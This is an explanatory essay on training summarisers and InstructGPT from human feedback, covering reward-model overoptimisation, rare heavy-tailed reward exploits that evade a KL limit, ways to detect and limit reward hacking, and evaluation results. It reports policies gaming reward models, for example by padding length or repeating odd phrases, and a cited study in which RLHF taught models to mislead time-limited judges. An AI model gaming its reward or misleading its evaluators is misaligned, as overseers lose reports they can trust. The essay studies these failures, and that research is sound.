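Random errors in a reward model make optimisation less efficient, but they don't necessarily make the policy worse. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then a summary that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1 point above average. The other point is error, but a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error can't explain their falling curves.

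Quality can fall when the reward model's error depends on the kind of summary. If longer summaries were always better in its training data, for example, the model might keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a starker example. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores very good and very bad summaries perfectly. But its scores for mediocre summaries, those within one standard deviation of average quality, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to mediocre summaries whose errors happened to be large and positive. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

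#### When a KL limit offers no protection

The main result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns rare, enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

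Suppose the chance that the supervised model writes a summary with a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A new policy writes such a summary once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 1, while its KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000000001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013 nats

At β = 0.05, the penalty for this change is less than 0.001. If the huge rewards are errors, the policy has gained one point of reward without improving its summaries. If the chance of a reward exceeding t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the same change would add about 0.99 nats of KL divergence, because the supervised model would almost never write a summary with a reward above 1,000.

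The failure can occur only if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not. Even then, the theorem proves only that such policies exist, and PPO may not find them. A training run of a million summaries would probably never include a one-in-a-billion summary, so PPO could not reinforce it unless milder versions led the policy towards it. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the policy would more likely keep moving away from the starting model, which could still improve quality. They worry more about a fixed KL target, because a policy that has reached the target can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme at the expense of ordinary quality.

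To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but such strings don't resemble a language model's output well. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

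This evidence is reassuring but limited. Sampling 16,000 texts can't rule out a one-in-a-billion exploit, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and neither reward model came from a summarisation project. Developers can also remove the danger by capping the reward. With a cap at 5, an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts adds about 0.005 to the average reward. A cap does little harm in summarisation, because no summary is hundreds of times better than an ordinary good one.

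A cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which can happen without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues attribute the falling curves reported by Gao and colleagues to errors that depend on quality, as in the example of the mediocre summaries.

### How far the comparisons can support optimisation

A larger set of comparisons should allow more optimisation before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much more. For M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

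√min(ln M, K)

The useful distance therefore grows with the logarithm of M. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends it by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The greatest possible gain is proportional to √ln M, so a tenfold increase in the 2020 dataset of 64,832 comparisons would raise it by about 10%.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and also reweighted the responses to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, ln M explained 99.0% and M itself 57.1%. These results barely distinguish √ln M from ln M, but the results for the larger proxies favoured √ln M. The trend also held when the researchers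 added noise that changed a third of the labels.

The formula is a poor guide to the exact stopping distance. For the 2020 data, ln M is 11.1, yet the final policies reached KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats and still wrote better summaries than the supervised models. The theory treats each response's quality as unrelated to any other's, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, whereas a real reward model generalises to similar ones. The experiments also used no human judgments and no policy trained with PPO, which tends to use more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

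### Finding the stopping point in practice

The most direct test is to have labellers compare summaries from several checkpoints with the references, then check the results against the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model scores every summary from a checkpoint 1.5 above its reference, which predicts that labellers will prefer the checkpoint's summaries 82% of the time. If they prefer them only 65% of the time, much of the apparent gain is reward model error. In the 2020 experiments, this gap opened before quality began to fall, so a widening gap is an early warning.

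The peak is hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat around it. In the numerical example for reinforcement learning, the gold score at 16 nats is only 0.1 below its maximum at 37. If those scores were logits, the checkpoint at 37 nats would win 52.5% of comparisons against the one at 16, and it would take about 1,600 comparisons to put that win rate two standard errors above 50%. When labelers can't separate two checkpoints, the one closer to the supervised model is the safer choice, because it loses little quality and the reward model is more reliable near the supervised model.

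Between rounds of human judgment, developers can track summary length and KL divergence with almost no extra effort. A steady rise in length suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model's preference for longer summaries. The average KL divergence can hide a rare but extreme exploit, so it helps to check the largest log ratios in each batch too. It also helps to count phrases that recur in summaries of unrelated posts, which would have exposed "stubbornly postponees" long before the KL divergence reached 250 nats.

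Disagreement between reward models is another easily measured signal. The two final reward models of 2020 preferred the same summary in 78.8% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but in only 71.4% of pairs from the trained policy. Part of the drop is probably because the policy's summaries were closer in quality, since labelers also agreed less on them. Disagreement is therefore a reason to collect human comparisons, but it doesn't prove overoptimisation.

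### Retraining and ensembles

Retraining the reward model on the new policy's summaries can move the peak further out. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the values of d add up across rounds. In the numerical example, one round of reinforcement learning to d = 6 gives a gold score of 1.51. Two rounds of d = 3, with a retrained reward model for the second, give about 1.28 each, or 2.55 in total. Splitting the same total d into k rounds raises the gold score by b × d × ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, which must break down when the rounds become very short.

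An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random seeds. The policy's reward can be their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. An exploit then has to work on several models at once. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, along with pessimistic adjustments, which lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. They also cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title gives the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

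Reward models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same mistakes, and averaging their scores does not remove them. Both of the final 2020 models, for example, undervalued edits that shortened a summary. Correcting a shared error requires new comparisons in which labelers reject the summaries that score well because of it.

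## Judging the finished summariser

A policy can earn a high reward without writing good summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare each finished model's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries written by the posters. A model scored 50% if labelers chose its summaries as often as the reference summaries.

### The main result on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the small policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large supervised model. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, so the method also benefited from a larger network.

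The policies copied about as much as the supervised models, unlike the "smart copiers" of 2019. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. The share was 46% for the larger policy, 49% for the supervised model of the same size and 61% for the pretrained model. The smaller policy copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, 53% against 49%. Both policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, so a researcher relying on ROUGE would have concluded that the training had made the models worse.

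### Controlling for length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI, the policies ended up writing summaries of the greatest length the task allowed. To estimate how much of the result came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It has two inputs, which models wrote the two summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths:

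ln[P(A preferred)/P(B preferred)] = q_A − q_B + c ln(length of A/length of B)

Here q is a quality score for each model, and c measures how strongly labelers favour longer summaries. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length.

As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and the policy's summaries are 25% longer than the references. The length term is then ln 1.25, or 0.22. A 70% preference is a logit of 0.85, and subtracting 0.22 leaves 0.63, or a preference of about 65%.

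Adjusting for length lowered the policies' results by roughly five percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size. When the researchers grouped summaries by length instead, the larger policy beat the supervised model at every length.

The regression may overcorrect for length. A longer summary can include one more important fact, and the regression counts the benefit of that fact as an effect of length. It also assumes that length has the same effect for every model. The comparison within length groups doesn't need that assumption, and it supports the same conclusion.

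### What improved

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage measures how much of the post's important information a summary includes, accuracy measures whether the post supports the summary's statements, and coherence measures how easy the summary is to read on its own. A single unsupported detail, however small, limited a summary's accuracy score to at most 5.

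The larger policy received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. It beat the supervised model on all four ratings, with the largest improvement in coverage. Coverage correlated strongly with overall quality across the models. Coherence was high for all of them, which left little room for improvement.

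Extra words help coverage more than any other quality, and these ratings were not adjusted for length, unlike the comparisons of Reddit summaries. Some of the rise from 20% to 45% therefore probably came from length. Accuracy improved less, and OpenAI acknowledges that the policy still wrote inaccurate summaries.

### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then gave the policies CNN/Daily Mail articles, without further training. These articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The policies kept writing Reddit-sized summaries, about half as long as those of models trained on news, which complicates the comparison.

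The table shows the average overall ratings. Its last column adjusts each rating to a summary length of 175 characters, the larger policy's average, using the published estimate of how much each model's rating rises per 100 extra characters.

| Summariser | Average length (characters) | Rating (1–7) | Rise per 100 characters | Rating adjusted to 175 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 | 4.59 |
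| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 | 4.70 |
| Policy, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 | 4.98 |
| Policy, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 4.94 |
| News sites' highlights | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.35 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.50 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 | 5.21 |

The clearest result on news comes from comparing the two 6.7-billion-parameter models trained only on Reddit posts. The policy scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised model, and the difference in length explains at most half of that gap. The supervised model scored below even the pretrained model, which was given only a few example summaries in its prompt. Training on comparisons transferred to news much better than training to imitate TL;DRs.

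It is less clear whether the policy matched the human highlights. OpenAI's public account claims that the larger policy's summaries are better than the highlights after controlling for length, but the paper says only that they are nearly as good. The answer depends on which summaries one adjusts. Lengthening the policy's summaries to 314 characters, at 0.87 points per 100 characters, would give a rating of 6.46, well above the highlights. But the policy's summaries varied in length by a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so this extends the trend more than four standard deviations beyond their average length. Shortening the highlights to 175 characters requires a much smaller extrapolation and leaves them slightly ahead. The paper's more cautious claim is therefore better supported.

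### Who judged the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained a group of labelers to apply the researchers' own standard. This group supplied the training comparisons, and labelers from it also judged the finished policies. The 61% result therefore shows that the policy learned that standard, but not that other readers would prefer its summaries by the same margin.

The supervised models were at a disadvantage here because they weren't trained on the labelers' preferences. They imitated Reddit users, who had their own ideas about how long a TL;DR should be and what it should include. Judges who valued brevity might have found a smaller gap.

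The researchers reply that this was their goal. They defined the task as writing summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. OpenAI adds that the method can optimise for a behaviour someone has already defined, but can't determine what that behaviour should be. For tasks on which people disagree more, OpenAI recommends hiring labelers from the groups the model will affect.

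In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 also judged the best policy's summaries better than the references. The gain was therefore not peculiar to the original labelers, although a language model may share some of their preferences, including the preference for longer summaries.

### How good the references were

Beating the reference summaries is a low bar. Reddit users wrote their TL;DRs quickly and for readers who had the whole post in front of them. The researchers' check found that some of the news highlights left out key points or added outside information.

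Lead-3 beat the highlights by three points or more in 20 cases, while the highlights won by a similar margin in only 7. Leaving out those 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of lead-3's 0.69-point advantage. A model can therefore beat such references on average by avoiding bad summaries, even if it never writes as well as a careful person. OpenAI accepts this point and says its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

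### Demonstrations at equal cost

A more serious objection is that the supervised baseline learned from free TL;DRs, while the policy benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. The experiment therefore changed both the training method and the quality of the human data. If the labelers had spent those hours writing summaries, a supervised model trained on them might have closed much of the gap.

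Stiennon and colleagues recognised this and said the baseline would have been too expensive. They also argued that comparisons are more likely to remain practical when writing a good example takes great skill or time.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a smaller version of the missing experiment a year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They had the same trained labelers write and compare summaries of short book passages, then trained 6-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the written summaries and the comparisons.

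Starting from 5,000 written summaries, adding 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as adding 5,000 more written summaries. Starting from 10,000, adding 10,000 comparisons worked significantly better than adding 10,000 more written summaries. Collecting comparisons also took a third of the labeler time needed for the same number of written summaries.

This is good evidence that comparisons become the better use of labelers' time, but only after supervised training has produced a reasonable starting model. The experiment covered one model size and passages from the opening parts of books, and its cost estimate left out the computing for reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how much of the 2020 gap came from careless TL;DRs.

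### Summarising whole books

The main aim of the book project was to train a model on a task that people can hardly judge. A labeler would need many hours to read a novel before comparing two summaries of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data this way would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their method.

In their method, a program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. These two steps repeat until one summary covers the whole book. At every stage, the model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same level, which cover what has happened so far. Labelers compare summaries of these short inputs and never have to read the book.

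The researchers also asked labelers how good a summary was given its number of words, which gives the policy less reason to write as much as the limit allows. This is simpler than correcting for length statistically afterwards, but it relies on labelers to allow for length correctly.

The team tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which could not have been in the training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it, then rated the models' summaries and each other's. The best 175-billion-parameter model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised training at this size but helped less at 6 billion parameters.

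The human summaries here came from people who had read the book and were trying to summarise it well, unlike many TL;DR writers. Book summarisation is also much harder, so the better references only partly explain why the policy lost.

Errors built up from one level to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who saw only that passage could easily have accepted the summary, and the mistake would then have carried into every later summary. Many of the full summaries also read like lists of events. Training on the higher levels did little to help, and models trained only on the first part of each book did about as well as those trained on all of it.

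### News summaries with better references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, replaced the weak references for news articles with new summaries. They paid six experienced freelance writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words. Crowd workers then rated the summaries for faithfulness (whether the article supports them), coherence and relevance. The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSUM, a dataset of BBC stories that uses each story's opening sentence as the reference.

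| Source of summaries | Share rated faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets' references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Instruct Davinci was OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained to carry out requests in ordinary language. Six judges compared its summaries of 100 articles with the freelancers' and overall preferred each equally often. But the judges hardly agreed with one another, because each had a stable preference for one style or the other. One judge, who had written summaries for the study in their own words, chose the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though these copied much more from the article. Training on written examples can therefore teach a different style from training on comparisons, even when the same person supplies both.

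Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning matters more than size. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, with no example summaries in the prompt, an instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters scored 4.02 for coherence, against 2.65 for the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But with five examples, GPT-3's coherence rose to 3.95 and its relevance slightly exceeded the small model's. Much of the small model's advantage therefore seems to have come from its ability to follow the request without examples.

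The study also can't show that human feedback caused the improvement. OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models, and the researchers list better training summaries and training on many tasks as other possible causes.

Imitating poor references can also make summaries less faithful. Raters judged 97% of Instruct Davinci's XSUM summaries faithful, but only 77% when the model was given five XSUM references as examples. Supervised training on such references probably does similar damage, which makes it more plausible that a supervised model trained on well-written summaries would have narrowed the 2020 gap.

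### Errors that raters miss

The 98% figure for faithfulness depends on crowd workers noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowd workers spot them. The researchers asked five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers in different tones, from cautious to authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

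| Tone requested | Misrepresents the request or source: crowd | Same: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Same: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive texts, while the researchers found more. In these texts, crowd workers reported factual errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone and knew what they were testing, but the pattern is the same for both kinds of error, and the gap between the crowd and the researchers is large.

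Assertive texts also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such judgements could therefore learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Llama 2 also differed from those models in other parts of its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

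The 2020 labelers were probably better able to notice errors, because the researchers trained and supervised them closely. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall ratings reflected errors more closely when people had to check for specific errors first. This check would be easy to add to a comparison task.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that, outside summarisation, RLHF raised time-limited judges' approval of answers and computer programs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers and programs more correct.

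### Whether preference training makes summaries more faithful

The effect of preference training on faithfulness seems to depend on the feedback. In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), labelers rewarded copying, which made summaries more accurate but less useful. In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), ratings for accuracy and coverage both rose.

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) varied the feedback. They collected summaries from 13 models of widely differing quality, covering 14,000 documents that included news, medical papers and meetings. Language models, rather than people, rated the summaries because detailed human feedback is expensive. One earlier project they cite spent over $30,000 on 2,025 summaries.

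The researchers tried four kinds of feedback. In the two simplest, a model gave each summary a single score from 1 to 5. One used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the other used a model with 70 billion. In the third, the larger model separately scored faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In the fourth and most detailed, it checked each sentence against the document and counted how many key facts the summary included. From each kind of feedback, the researchers formed 92,000 pairs of a good summary and a clearly worse one, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by direct preference optimisation.

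| Feedback used in training | Feedback's correlation with human ratings | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Single score, 8B rater | 0.36 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| Single score, 70B rater | 0.47 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Three scores, 70B rater | 0.59 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Sentence and fact checks, 70B rater | 0.65 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

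The weakest feedback made the summaries slightly less faithful, while the most detailed feedback roughly halved the gap to a perfect score. The most detailed feedback raised the small model's score to 0.931, the same as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not been trained on feedback. Training the larger model on the same feedback raised its score to 0.950.

These scores come from an automated evaluation of the same three qualities that the detailed feedback rewarded, so they may overstate the advantage of the version trained on that feedback. The drop from 0.864 to 0.836 is also small. Still, faithfulness improved at each step as the feedback agreed more closely with human ratings, which suggests that the quality of the feedback matters more than simply using preference training. Song and colleagues tested models available in 2024, so the scores don't show how often newer models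 make unsupported statements.

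## Extending the method to instructions: the InstructGPT results

The 2020 policies were trained only to summarise. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the same three steps to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to follow a wide range of instructions. They trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called them InstructGPT.

### The prompts and the labelers

Most of the prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and put all of each user's prompts in just one of the training, validation and test sets. Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models.

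Of the 33,207 prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, and only 4.2%, or about 1,400, asked for a summary.

| Dataset | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
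| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The supervised dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Labelers often wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made many prompts from it by choosing different examples each time.

The researchers hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts involved violence, sex or politics, so candidates took a screening test. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were best, and graded the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. They also asked which cultural groups and topics each candidate felt able to judge. They aimed for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively. The chosen labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, similar to the 2020 rate, although the tasks were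 far more varied.

While collecting the training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later used to judge the policy.

### Changes to the training

Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three policies, whereas the 2020 work used a separate one for each policy size. They also initialised the value function from this reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was unstable and PPO would have needed much more compute. Sharing one reward model also makes the policies easier to compare.

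Supervised training lasted 16 epochs. The models were overfitting after one epoch by the usual measure, the log probability of held-out responses, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. The researchers therefore chose the final supervised models by reward score.

For PPO, the team set β to 0.02, compared with 0.05 in 2020, though the two reward models' scores may not be on the same scale. They also had people rate policies trained with different values of β, and the ratings were best at 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. This is useful evidence for the KL penalty because it comes from human ratings rather than a second reward model. Each policy generated 256,000 responses in training, about eight per prompt.

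The main addition was a version of PPO called PPO-ptx, which mixes ordinary language-model training into the policy update. It maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + κ E[log π(z)]

where z is a passage from the text on which GPT-3 was originally trained and κ sets the weight of the new term. (The paper writes κ as γ, the symbol used earlier for the discount factor.) The first part is the objective from summarisation. The second raises the probability of the original training text, just as pretraining did. The researchers set κ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every response, which doubled the training time. Unless they say otherwise, "InstructGPT" means a PPO-ptx model.

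Even so, training the largest policy with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, about 60 times as much.

### What labelers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

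GPT-3 was not built to follow instructions, so a fairer comparison gives it a prompt that shows it what to do. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the final one. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to this prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to it more often than not.

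The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its early versions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

The small model's win shows how badly GPT-3's default behaviour suited these customers, not that the small model was more capable. With worked examples in the prompt, the smallest InstructGPT scored 58.3 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, while the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8. Zhang and colleagues later found something similar for news summaries.

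InstructGPT also made mistakes that probably came from the feedback. The largest model, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose because they had told labelers to reward modesty about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to reward hedging in general. They also found that the model did poorly when asked for a summary with a set number of sentences.

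### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning compared

The 85% figure reflects both supervised training on written responses and reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 73.4% of the time, plus or minus 2 points.

On the logit scale, InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by 1.7 and the supervised model by 1.0. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the supervised model leads GPT-3 by the remaining 0.7 and would win about 67% of comparisons with it. Reinforcement learning would then have contributed more than supervised training on demonstrations did.

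This division is only approximate. The same arithmetic puts GPT-3 with the good prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, while the paper ranks it slightly behind. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the difference, but they also mean that supervised training may have been little better than careful prompting.

The two models also differ in more than reinforcement learning. The policy started from a separate supervised model, trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, whereas the baseline had trained for 16 epochs without it. More importantly, the policy benefited from rankings of outputs for 33,207 further prompts, so the two methods used unequal amounts of labelers' time, as in the TL;DR results.

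The choice of demonstrations mattered, however. The researchers fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Each copy trained on about a million examples, but labelers preferred the supervised model, trained on 12,725 demonstrations, more than 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

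### Invented facts

In closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation and answering questions about a supplied text, the response should use only information in the prompt. Labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's responses to such tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is the result most relevant to summarisation, but the figures combine summaries with other tasks, and because the comparison is with GPT-3, the improvement can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

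The only results specific to summarisation are ROUGE-L scores on CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. They are of little use because the paper prints the same twelve numbers for both datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error.

The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Human judges rated InstructGPT's answers as both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

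Automatic scoring made the gain look larger, with the share of truthful and informative answers rising from 25% to 69% for the largest model. Two of TruthfulQA's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, warned the team that this scoring overstated the PPO models' gains, so the human results are more reliable. However, those results concern facts about the world, which a summariser seldom needs if it stays within its source.

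### Toxicity and bias

In the toxicity test, the models continued sentence openings from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. When told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

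The training made the models better at following instructions, including harmful ones. This is consistent with the labelers' instructions to put helpfulness first. People rated the supervised model the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model that assigns both sentences the same probability has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and the researchers treated lower entropy as a sign of more bias. On Winogender, which tests pronouns and occupations, the largest InstructGPT had an entropy of 0.737 and GPT-3 had 0.735. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy was lower than GPT-3's, at 0.696 against 0.796.

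That drop is hard to interpret because entropy falls whenever a model becomes more certain, whether it favours the stereotype or its opposite. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern. The tests show no reduction in bias, and they are only weak evidence that the method made it worse.

### The alignment tax

Training on human preferences made GPT-3 worse at some tasks it could already do. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax because it results from training a model to behave as people want. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

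| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO lost nearly 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training recovered all of the SQuADv2 loss and most of the translation loss, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Labelers liked the resulting model, PPO-ptx, about as much as the plain PPO model.

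PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of the gap between GPT-3 and plain PPO was already present in the supervised model, and PPO-ptx barely narrowed it.

#### Why a larger KL coefficient did not work

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so the team tried raising β to preserve old skills. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3, so that the penalty would pull the policy towards a model that still had those skills. They raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value, but the reward fell sharply and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered.

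The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses that the policy writes to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts involve reading comprehension or translation, so the policy can change a great deal on such tasks with almost no penalty. The extra term in PPO-ptx acts on pretraining text, which covers a much wider range of language. With the usual anchor, even a very large β would only return the policy to the supervised model, which had already lost some of the skills.

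On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a weight κ of 20 or more reversed the losses on DROP and SQuADv2. Higher values lowered the reward but hardly changed people's ratings.

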